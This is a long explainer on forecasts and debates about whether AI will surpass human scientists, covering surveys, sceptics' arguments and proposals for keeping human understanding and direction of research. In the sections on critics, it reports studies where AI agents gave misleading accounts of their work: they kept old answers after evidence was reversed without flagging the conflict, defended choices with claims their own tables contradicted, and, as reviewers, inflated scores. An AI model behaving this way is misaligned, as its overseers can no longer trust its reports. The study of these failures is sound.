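Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, predicted about a decade ago that the best physicist would be a machine in 100 years. King and Zenil cite this prediction and estimates from a 2020 workshop on the Nobel Turing Challenge. Participants expected systems at Levels Two and Three of automation to be in widespread use within five years, Level Four within 10 to 15 years, and Level Five, fully automated science, within 20 to 30 years (2040 to 2050).

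The five-year forecast looks partly right. AI tools for single parts of research are common, but much everyday use is more modest than Level Three. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. Level Four is probably still rare. In his opinion piece, King counted only about 100 AI scientists worldwide, including self-driving laboratories.

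King told AIhub that he had thought the 2050 goal was becoming less likely until large language models appeared. His 2026 survey describes progress as "ahead of schedule". As a founder of the challenge, King is hardly a neutral judge, but several other forecasts have also turned out too slow.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. People had solved only one of these seven famous mathematics problems in 25 years. The median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came less than a year after the survey closed. The 10% estimate may still have been reasonable, since events with that probability sometimes happen, but the solution counts more heavily against the reasons many of the sceptics gave. They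 doubted that the current kind of AI could solve such a problem at all, because they thought a solution would need deep new concepts.

A question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) had a median answer of December 2033, from just 14 forecasters. But to qualify, an AI system had to work independently and its proof had to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so the forecasters may have allowed part of that time for human referees.

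Forecasts have also underestimated more ordinary progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimates the length of software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The best figure when the survey began, less than three weeks earlier, was 1.5 hours.

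*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 no better than people who expected it later. This result is not evidence that the earliest dates for superhuman AI are right. The two groups can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether high scores will lead to much wider effects.

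### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they concern different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date changed by more than 69 years when surveys asked AI researchers about the full automation of labour instead of "high-level machine intelligence". The table also includes forecasts from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* and from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026).

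| Who answered | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 (median) |
| Participants in a survey about AI progress in 2025 (AI Futures Project) | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 (median) |
| Experts, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 2050 (median) |
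| Superforecasters in the same survey | The same | 2047 (median) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could meet this standard without matching the best scientists, who are well above the 90th percentile, or being able to run a laboratory. A system that exceeded every physicist could also fail to meet it because it did legal work poorly, so the 2050 forecast is not really about science.

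The median year of 2050 also assumes that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20%, AGI becomes more likely than not some years after 2050. Still, expectations of AI's impact by 2040 have risen. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated that impact on a ten-point scale in two surveys nine months apart, the average rating rose in both groups.

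Scientists are optimistic, at least about the speed of discovery. Liao and colleagues report that 98% of respondents expected AI to increase it in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the 250 respondents were asked to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. Someone who expected it in nine and a half years would count among the 98%. The survey was part of OpenAI's study of its own users, and its results don't show whether machines will make better discoveries than people.

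Lifland and colleagues make the most dramatic forecast, which is earlier than OpenAI's 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. Less than three months before, the group member with the earliest forecast had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Their simple extrapolations from recent trends mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

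The evidence for so confident a date is thin. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate was anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and some of the extrapolations use companies' own reports of how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and admit that their modelling may contain errors. AI research is also unusual in that most of its experiments run on computers, so success there would not show that machines could outdo biologists in the lab. Still, Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work, and better than top experts at virtually every task, will arrive before 2028. Of these forecasts, this is the closest to a prediction that machines will surpass the best scientists. The group does not welcome the prospect and wants AI companies to pause or slow down before it happens.

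## The case that machines cannot do the whole of science

Sceptics argue that machines cannot do all of science, though few deny that they can do useful research. Some of their reasons apply to any possible machine, while others apply only to the systems that companies build today.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case against today's systems in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They call discovery autonomous only if a system does everything from choosing the problem to communicating the result without meaningful human involvement. They think this is possible, but not through larger models and better surrounding software alone, because many of the problems start with how developers train the models. They make an exception for mathematics, where a proof checker can report a mistake within seconds. Making a new material, by contrast,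 can take months, and someone still has to interpret the result.

### Recombining old ideas

Language models learn from what people have already written, so perhaps they can only rearrange it. *The Industrialization of Research*, an essay from July 2026, illustrates the objection with special relativity, which "required abandoning, not recombining" the concepts that physicists had in 1905. In Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, the philosopher Alessandra Buccella points out that AlphaFold could predict protein structures only because people had already worked out many others for it to learn from.

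In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into three categories. Category A covers new solutions and capabilities, such as a better weather forecast. Category B covers new equations and laws, such as Kepler's. Category C covers new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as calculus or general relativity. They find AI discoveries in A and B but none in C.

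They also think the best-known AI work is moving away from C. Early programs such as BACON searched for equations, while newer ones such as the weather model GraphCast predict accurately without producing equations. Einstein worked in the opposite direction, starting from abstract principles, finding a theory that satisfied them, and only then looking for evidence.

Shalyt and colleagues argue that the hard part for AI is judging which odd idea deserves years of work, not coming up with new ideas, which a large enough search can do. Scientists rarely write down how they make that judgement, so models have little to learn it from. Developers also train models to give answers that look sensible to most people in a field, and revolutionary ideas usually don't look sensible at first.

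Shalyt and colleagues attribute this limit to present systems and see no fundamental limit on AI creativity. They give two examples from mathematics. An OpenAI model combined techniques from two fields to disprove Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that was hard to understand until mathematicians worked out the geometry behind it.

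These results surprised people, but they did not clearly introduce new concepts. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician writes that a major new idea "would have been disturbing", and apparently did not find one in the proof. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) offers some evidence that models do more than imitate. It finds that when proving propositions from Euclid's *Elements*, AI tends to build long chains from basic tools, where people cite later, more established results. But these proofs still work within Euclid's system and do not introduce a new one.

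To refute the claim, a machine would have to introduce a principle or concept that scientists adopt because it explains more than the old one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing for this ability without waiting for a revolution, by training a model only on material from before 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Shalyt and colleagues mention one recent attempt, Machina Mirabilis. Willison describes a model trained on text from before 1931, whose developers raise the same question, but that text could already include general relativity.

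Passing the test would be strong evidence, as long as the testers' choice of hints did not give away the answer. A failure would be weaker evidence, because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on.

The great proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 do not settle whether machines can do the whole of science. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) explains why with an example from nineteenth-century algebra. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of degree five or higher. Mathematicians have largely forgotten his proof, but Évariste Galois's later theory of the same subject transformed algebra. AI systems have certainly produced results like Abel's, but nobody can yet tell whether they have produced anything like Galois's.

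*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, came out as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, with no conventional paper. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". If the code contains a new concept, someone still has to find it. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, predicted that AI would be proposing new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years. If mathematicians came to rely on those definitions, that would refute the claim for mathematics.

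### Human scientists mostly recombine too

The obvious reply is that hardly any human scientist does what Einstein did. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) accept this in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, conceding that "perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers" already consist of extensions and recombinations. They welcome AI scientists, and some of them built Denario, a team of agents discussed in the paper, but they want to reserve conceptual change for people. They expect machines to explore, at enormous scale, the ideas already latent in existing knowledge, which they call "the adjacent possible", a term borrowed from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. People would decide which of these ideas matter and create new frameworks.

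Even the famous exceptions drew on existing ideas. Bisht and colleagues say that Claude Shannon founded information theory by combining probability theory with electrical engineering. Einstein formulated general relativity using geometry that mathematicians had already developed. So a system that "only recombines" might still produce a revolution if it found the right combination.

This reply shows that machines could do most of what scientists do, but not that they could do everything. Someone would still have to do the rare remainder. But Jimenez and colleagues give little reason to think only people could do it. They trace human creativity to sustained attention, frustration and awe, and say that framing meaningful questions "remains deeply human". Yet they suggest that the ability to reason about the universe may not depend on "any uniquely biological faculty". If that is right, it is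 hard to see why conceptual change should be an exception. Their division of labour makes more sense as a description of 2026, or as a view about who should be responsible for science, than as a limit on what machines can do.

### Choosing the question

Chenhao Tan begins *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* (2025) by observing that people, unlike trees and bacteria, value science, and that which problems they consider important depends on their goals. Money and attention are limited, so choosing to study one disease means choosing not to study another. Tan argues that even a machine that chose well could not be accountable for its choices. This claim is about machines in principle, so better models would not change it.

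Bisht and colleagues illustrate the problem with solid electrolytes, the materials that carry lithium ions through a solid-state battery. A program called MatterGen can propose materials with almost any property a person specifies. But someone has to decide whether batteries most need higher conductivity, greater stability or easier manufacturing. A material that does well on one of these may do badly on another.

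They also worry that AI makes people worse at this choice by drawing them towards whatever is easy to measure. They cite Hao and colleagues, who studied 41.3 million papers and found that scientists using AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63%. That reduction is small, and it concerns the choices people make when they have AI tools, so it does not show how well a machine would choose.

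Tan's argument concerns the authority to decide whose needs come first, whereas recognising a fruitful question is more like a skill. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) places this skill at the core of research, and Shalyt and colleagues consider it the main thing that AI lacks. To test this, a funder could ask scientists and an AI system to choose research problems, hide who chose which, pay for work on all of them and compare the results years later. If the machine's problems led to better science, the claim that AI lacks this skill would be false. The famous proofs of 2026 don't test the claim, because people had posed the questions, as Bernhard Riemann did when he stated his hypothesis in 1859.

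No experiment could refute Tan's claim about accountability, because it concerns who ought to answer for a decision. But the claim still allows machines to do the science. A government could decide to reduce deaths from malaria and let a machine choose every hypothesis and experiment, and people could still answer for the goal they had set. Funding agencies already give human scientists similar freedom.

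### Critics who think alike

Human scientists are often wrong, and science depends on other scientists noticing their mistakes. Buccella calls science a social enterprise that works through debate and shared standards. Bisht and colleagues therefore think it is unfair to compare an AI system with one biased human. They think the right comparison is with a whole scientific community, including its reviewers, rivals and people who repeat experiments.

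Bisht and colleagues give the example of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the theory of crystals ruled out. Other scientists were hostile for years, but Shechtman had discovered quasicrystals, and he won a Nobel Prize for it in 2011. Bisht and colleagues suspect that a statistical model would have discarded the pattern. Most human experts rejected it too, so the case mainly shows the value of having at least one person who disagrees.

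To find out whether AI systems disagree enough, they gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology. Each model read each paper and proposed a new hypothesis, ten separate times. The researchers converted every hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and compared embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity:

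similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. The researchers also calculated the effective number of different ideas in each set of ten hypotheses, using a measure called the Vendi score:

effective number = exp(−Σ λ<sub>i</sub> ln λ<sub>i</sub>)

The λ<sub>i</sub> are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by ten. Ten identical hypotheses give 1, and ten completely unrelated ones give 10.

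| Measure | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, same model and same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity, models from different companies and same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Similarity, different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Effective number of ideas, one model asked ten times | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Effective number of ideas, ten models asked once each | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Effective number of ideas, ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

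Asking ten models instead of one therefore added less than one effective idea. This is good evidence that current models give similar answers by default, and it is relevant to the hope that a million copies would search more widely than people do.

But the experiment had no human comparison. Ten biologists who read the same paper might also suggest similar next steps, especially since the instructions asked for a hypothesis based on a gap that the paper identified. The researchers also did not ask the models to differ from one another. They suspect that the convergence comes partly from the last stage of training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer. They did not compare models before and after that stage, so the experiment cannot confirm this.

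A system could also correct itself if it responded to contrary evidence. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs by agents in eight scientific domains. In 68% of the runs examined for reasoning, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. The agent revised a belief because evidence contradicted it in only 26% of them. Bisht and colleagues rely on these figures, but the two teams share two members, and the models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old.

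Newer models have the same weakness. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests of agents using models such as Claude Opus 5.5. The testers secretly altered the data behind a question. When they reversed the evidence, the agents followed it in only 61% of runs. When they removed the evidence, the agents reported in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but gave the original answer anyway in 84% of those runs. A scientist might also distrust data that contradicted well-known biology, but in most of the runs where agents kept the old answer after a reversal, they never mentioned a conflict.

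In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), an agent working on a particle physics problem rejected a false claim that the testers had planted. It then defended its choice of measurement with three claims that its own tables contradicted. Five agents had to find a suitable measurement without any suggestions, and none succeeded.

This seems to be a limit of present systems. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. When the researchers added a procedure for recording hypotheses, evidence and degrees of belief, the agent revised its beliefs in both directions. Such a record lets other people check what caused each change, though it does not guarantee good judgement.

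AI reviewers are not yet a good substitute for human critics. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that these reviewers overrate papers written by AI and reward overconfident claims. A proof checker or a laboratory test is a more independent check. To refute this part of the sceptics' case, a group of AI systems would have to propose as wide a range of hypotheses as a human community and catch as many of one another's errors. The tests from 2026 suggest that they do not, although in mathematics a proof checker can catch errors even if all the systems think alike.

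### Full automation at a conference

Bisht and colleagues also cite a "controlled study" in which people and AI together produced the best work, and quality declined under full automation. Their source, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), reports statistics from an online conference, not from a controlled study. The conference, held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author.

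The organisers received 253 complete submissions. Three AI models reviewed each one, human experts reviewed the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. The human co-authors reported how much of the work AI did in each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiment, analysing the results and writing the paper. Papers for which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers.

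These percentages correspond to about 59 fully automated submissions and seven acceptances, so the organisers accepted roughly 12% of these papers and 21% of the others. If automation made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. Papers for which AI did more than half the work at every stage made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of acceptances, so they were accepted almost as often as the rest.

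Nobody assigned projects at random to full automation or collaboration. People who left everything to the AI may have cared less about the result or chosen easier topics. The AI reviewers also decided which papers the human experts would see, and their standards varied widely. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the positive results.

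The Agents4Science conference provides weak evidence that human involvement improved AI-led papers in 2025. A better test would randomly assign the same research problems to fully automated systems and to teams that include people, and have experts judge the results without knowing which group produced them. The conference also provides little evidence about laboratory work, because it excluded papers that relied substantially on wet-lab experiments by human authors.

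### Skill that nobody writes down

Laboratory work involves knowledge that scientists rarely publish. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge, and Bisht and colleagues follow him in arguing that people cannot put all of it into words. An experienced researcher may notice that a curve has the wrong shape without being able to say exactly why. In battery research, a published electrolyte recipe may regularly produce unwanted by-products that it does not mention. A model trained only on papers is not exposed to how scientists deal with such problems.

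Papers also leave out most failures. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which Paul Raccuglia and others trained a program on records that included failed attempts to make certain crystals. The program then predicted the conditions for making new crystals more accurately than experienced chemists did. So a machine can learn from failures once someone records them, and the obstacle in that case was missing data.

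Polanyi's point is harder to answer. If nobody can put a skill into words, an AI cannot, even in principle, learn it from text alone. But apprentices do not learn laboratory skills from text alone either. They watch, try things and see what goes wrong, and a robot with cameras and sensors might do the same. Bisht and colleagues themselves recommend training AI on videos of laboratory procedures with comments by experienced researchers.

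They also point to GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Other researchers had independently made 736 of them by the time the results came out, but nobody had tried to make most of the others, so this figure is not a success rate. However, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri assessed the proposed crystals and found that the overwhelming majority were not new, could not be made with current technology or had no practical use.

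Kitano's evidence that robots could automate most experimental protocols covers only the steps that scientists write down, so it does not answer the objection. A better test would be to give a robotic laboratory published recipes with undocumented problems and measure whether it gets them to work as often as a skilled technician does. Bisht and colleagues found that few computer-designed candidates for solid electrolytes had been tested in a laboratory, so there is still little evidence either way in that field.

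## The case that people should keep doing science even if machines do it better

In December 2025, a panel at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, discussed plans to replace people at every level of the scientific process. Julian Togelius, who works on AI at New York University, stood up in the audience and called this evil. The room was full of researchers, most of them young, who were there because they loved research. Togelius asked the panelists why they wanted to take away the chance to contribute to science.

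One panelist asked Togelius whether he would prefer the joy of doing science to a cure for cancer and immortality. He answered that science is already making great progress with people in charge, so a cure will come eventually. Removing people might bring it sooner, but he did not think this would be worth it "if that means we can never do science again".

Another panelist pointed out that many people still play chess, although computers are much better at it, and suggested that people could likewise do science as a hobby, far from the frontier, perhaps filling in gaps that AI systems weren't working on. Togelius rejected the suggestion because, although he loves games, he finds playing them much less meaningful than adding to human knowledge.

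After the panel, some researchers told Togelius that automation was a train, which people could either board or stand in front of. He replied that it was a truck, and that people should grab the steering wheel. Others told him that there would always be tasks only people could do. Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, has similarly predicted that scientists will "move up the food chain", as quoted in Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer argue in Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026) that scientists have more left to do than ever. Togelius hopes such people are right, since he objects only to strong automation, which would make people redundant.

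If the optimists are right, society can have both human scientists and faster cures. Choosing between them is hard only if machines can do every part of research better than people.

### The argument from meaning

Togelius thinks that expanding humanity's collective knowledge is the most meaningful thing people can do. Strong automation would end their part in it, and he thinks we should never let this happen unless people can move into equally meaningful roles. He says the same about art, music and game design. In a later post, he adds that most people want society to depend on them, at least in some small way, and will be very angry if it doesn't.

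Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports on an MIT survey of 268 early-career mathematicians, in which 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 of them would feel very unhappy and only six very happy. Some of this may be worry about jobs, since 76% also expected tenured posts to become harder to get. But the unhappiness at the thought of AI solving their own problem suggests that many of them value research for more than the salary.

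Chess is a good analogy for researchers who value the activity of research, but not for those who value the difference it makes. *Math after AI* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, notes that chess is thriving and predicts that people will go on making and sharing mathematical discoveries. But chess players compete with each other, so it doesn't matter to them that a program could beat them both. A biologist looking for the cause of a disease is trying to help patients, and if a machine has already found the cause, finding it again won't help them. The analogy therefore doesn't address the concern of Togelius, who wants people's contributions to make a difference.

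But this is also the weak point of his argument. Suppose a surgeon finds operating deeply meaningful, but a machine in the next room loses half as many patients. The surgeon can go on saving lives only if someone keeps the machine switched off, and the patients would have good reason to object. Similarly, if society held back better machines so that scientists could still make important discoveries, the scientists would matter only because the machines were held back.

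Online critics accused Togelius of putting researchers' satisfaction ahead of patients' lives. People may accept a higher risk of cancer for a more meaningful life, but imposing that risk on others is much harder to justify. Most people also never get to do research, so a warehouse worker with cancer, for example, would lose little and might live longer if machines took over research.

Togelius in turn accuses researchers who automate science of selfishness, because they get the satisfaction of inventing new AI methods while leaving the next generation no chance to contribute. This is a fair criticism of their motives, but it doesn't help patients who need new treatments.

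### Science that cures nobody

The argument from meaning does better in subjects where nobody is waiting for the answer. Hogg (2026), in *Why do we do astrophysics?*, defends human research in a field that he says has "no clinical value", by which he means that its results have no practical use. An astrophysicist at New York University, he has spent years measuring such things as the volume of the universe and the local density of dark matter, and says that none of his results has affected any human outcome. Nothing depends on whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old. (He makes an exception for the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth.)

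Hogg follows Immanuel Kant's principle that people are always ends and never merely means. A professor should give a graduate student a task because the student will benefit from it, not just because someone has to do it. So Hogg dislikes hearing that a language model does some task "better than a graduate student", a comparison that treats students as labour when they are there to learn.

Hogg also claims that astrophysicists don't do their work to find out the answers. Anyone who can get a PhD in the subject could earn enough in another job to pay several astrophysicists, who would find the answers sooner. Jim Simons did something close to this when he funded research with his hedge fund earnings. People who choose to do astrophysics themselves must therefore want to do it more than they want the results. Hogg admits that this assumes astrophysicists are rational, and the argument surely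 overestimates how many of them could get rich. Still, wanting to take part does seem to explain the career better than wanting a more precise figure for the age of the universe.

This explains why astrophysicists want to do research, but not why anyone else should pay for it. Hogg considers nearly all funding in his field a gift that scientists must not waste, and he concedes that they may not be able to ignore a machine that does something important efficiently. But some of the public benefits he lists require people to do the work. Most of his PhD students go into other technical jobs, for example, and a machine that did their research for them would not train them.

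He rejects both simple policies, which he calls "let-them-cook" and "ban-and-punish". *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his reasons. If machines did most of the research, astronomy would end as a human activity, because people could not coexist with AI that might eventually write papers at millions of times their rate. He argues that a complete ban would also fail.

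Hogg's argument applies to much of pure mathematics and cosmology, but he does not extend it to medicine. For sciences that can help people, he writes, "there might be room for debate". A defense of human research in those sciences needs reasons that would matter to patients as well as researchers.

### Understanding as an aim of science

Togelius has since made such an argument himself, in *Advice for young researchers* (Togelius, 2026). He wrote in November that an AI agent could take a research idea and return a finished paper. In his field, the result was usually solid but boring, and would once have been a respectable first paper for a PhD student. He was nevertheless hiring PhD students for a new laboratory, and told them that understanding is what really matters. One of his reasons is that people need it to guide the agents, which will stop being true if the agents no longer need guidance.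 His other reason, that understanding is "arguably the main goal of science", would still hold if the agents improved.

Other scientists have said the same of their own fields. Chu (2026), in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster as saying, "For math to be important, it has to have human understanding." The cosmologist Trotta (2026), in *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, describes academia's primary aim as "advancing knowledge for humans". Trotta worries that universities will replace PhD fellowships with much cheaper AI agents, and that scientific literacy could then decline within years.

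Heidari and Mohseni develop this idea most fully. They assume that AI is better at the core tasks of science, so their case cannot rely on its mistakes. Their principle is that science has an indispensable aim, "durable, collective human understanding of the world", which people pursue for their own ends and values.

- **Understanding** is more than knowledge. People can know that a drug works because a reliable source told them, but to understand it they have to grasp for themselves how and why.
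- It is **collective** because no scientist can understand everything. A community can share the work, as long as its members can check and challenge one another. If every member trusts the others and nobody grasps the result, the community does not understand it.
- It is **durable** only if each generation teaches the next. An archive that nobody can explain does not count.
- **Human ends and values** determine which understanding is worth having, since the facts alone cannot.

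They give three reasons to care about human understanding. The first is that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake. The second is that a society that understands what it relies on can foresee, diagnose and correct failures, including those of its AI systems. An AI that is more accurate than scientists today may not stay accurate in a new domain, and may not pursue human goals. The third is self-determination, because a society cannot decide together what to do with something it cannot contest or correct.

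The intrinsic reason is close to Togelius's argument from meaning, although anyone who learns some science can enjoy understanding it. The other two reasons are about protecting everyone, including people who never study science. If a medicine turns out to cause liver damage after ten years, its users need someone who can find out why, whether or not that person enjoys the work.

The instrumental reason would weaken if people could confirm independently that AI systems were reliable and shared their aims. Heidari and Mohseni accept this, but say that the other two reasons would remain just as strong.

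### Is AI so different from other experts and tools?

Heidari and Mohseni answer five objections. One is that scientists already rely on people who understand things they do not, so they could rely on an AI in the same way. A biologist, for example, may trust a statistician's method without following the proof. They reply that the statistician understands the method, and other people can question the statistician about it and hold them to account. If no person understands an AI's result, the community has nobody to question or hold to account in this way. The philosopher Ortmann has argued that an AI needs only an established record of reliability. Heidari and Mohseni answer that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but not for understanding.

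This reply is persuasive only when no one can understand the AI's result, or when no one has studied it. An AI that is better than people at research might also be better at teaching, and people could then close the gap in understanding by asking it to explain. *Math after AI* suggests that this could happen. People have always used abstractions to compress difficult ideas, which is why undergraduates can now learn quantum mechanics, and AI might do the same with its own findings.

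A related objection is that science loses understanding all the time. Few researchers, for example, could do by hand the calculations that their statistical software does. But Heidari and Mohseni point out that when scientists stopped doing such tasks, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as the specialists who make the tools. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can do the whole research cycle, including the criticism that would reveal its mistakes. In 1976, a computer checked more cases of the four-colour theorem than anyone could read, but people had designed the proof's strategy, whereas the newest machine proofs may not have a strategy that any person understands.

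They fear that understanding will erode gradually until nobody can analyse the knowledge that everyone relies on. Jimenez and colleagues share this worry, and are less concerned about malicious uses of AI than about scientists who hand over their judgement without noticing. There is limited evidence that this can happen to individuals. In an experiment that Heidari and Mohseni cite, people who had AI help while learning a new programming library later understood it less well and were worse at debugging, and the help saved them no significant time. This is far from a whole field losing its understanding of its subject, but it matters because fields depend on individuals becoming experts.

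### Why the understanding has to be human

Another objection is that if AI systems can explain and criticise claims, perhaps they count as members of the scientific community and their understanding is part of the community's. Heidari and Mohseni reply that people would still lack the understanding they need to govern their own world. They also say that present AI systems cannot answer for their claims, because they have no reputation to lose and the community cannot punish them as it can its members. Togelius says more bluntly that an AI system "fears neither death nor taxes and cannot go to jail".

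Communities decide whom to hold responsible, and have changed their minds before. Heidari and Mohseni therefore leave open whether people might one day share the direction of science with AI. The first part of their reply doesn't depend on this. They define the aim of science as human understanding, so an AI cannot achieve it for us, however much it understands. This will not convince someone who thinks that science aims at understanding by any mind.

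The remaining objection to human control is that an AI might identify what people value more accurately than any funding agency does. Researchers and funding agencies mostly set priorities among themselves, and patients and the public have little say. A system that combined everyone's preferences might produce fairer priorities.

Heidari and Mohseni would welcome such a system as an adviser, but not as the decision-maker. They compare the choice to an election. Even if a computer could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and vote. People also form their values partly by arguing about them, so there may be no finished set of preferences for the AI to read.

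The comparison works for large decisions, such as how much to spend on cancer or on malaria. It is a weaker defence of current practice, because a committee of twelve professors is not an electorate. Heidari and Mohseni agree that current practice falls short and want to include more people in these decisions. If that never happens, patients might reasonably prefer the AI's choice to the committee's.

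### When to hand a task to AI

From their principle, Heidari and Mohseni derive a test in two parts.

1. **Human understanding.** Scientists should delegate a task only if their community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims without the AI, and will keep the skills to do so.
2. **Human direction.** Accountable people should judge which questions matter and what findings mean for human ends. The public and its institutions set the goals, while researchers direct the scientific process.

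The tasks that researchers can delegate to AI depend on where a study's understanding comes from. In a systematic review of well-organised literature, understanding comes mainly from putting the findings together, so AI can find and screen the papers. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people being studied is itself the method, so an AI interviewer would change the research as well as speed it up. Checking results is the easiest work to hand over, provided people understand what the AI is checking.

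The strictest rules are for beginners, who should choose questions, carry out methods and interpret results without AI until they can do so competently. More experienced researchers can delegate more.

Other people can't tell whether a scientist thought of an interpretation before or after asking an AI. Heidari and Mohseni therefore rely on existing checks, such as oral examinations, talks and replies to reviewers. A researcher passes if they can explain and defend the work without help, however much they used AI to produce it. For each research question and each conclusion, a named person must be able to give reasons for accepting it and have real authority to reject the AI's proposal.

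Their own paper is an example. Heidari discloses that Anthropic's model Claude suggested the wording of the two-part test and the definition of durable collective human understanding. She accepted the suggestions with minor changes, and she and Mohseni take responsibility for the result. Their rules allow this as long as the two of them can defend the words.

People can direct research without approving every step. If a robotic laboratory tests 1,000 compounds a day and a person needs ten minutes to approve each one, the approvals would occupy about 21 people working eight hours a day. Heidari and Mohseni allow people to delegate routine choices as long as they keep control of the standards, so a researcher could instead approve the rule for selecting compounds.

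### A drug that nobody can explain

Findings can be useful before anyone understands them, so Heidari and Mohseni want papers to label each finding as *verified* or *understood*. A verified finding has passed a check that the scientific community accepts, such as a replication or a formal proof. An understood finding is a verified one that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest.

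One of their examples is lithium, which psychiatrists use to treat bipolar disorder although nobody fully understands how it works. If an AI system discovered a similar drug, their recommendations would divide the work roughly as follows.

| Stage | What AI could do | What people would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Suggest diseases and research questions | Patients, funders and the public set priorities; a named researcher answers for the question |
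| Finding the drug | Propose methods and screen thousands of compounds | Researchers understand the method well enough to judge whether it fits |
| Testing it | Check the data and repeat the analysis | Researchers understand the trial and any correction that changes its result |
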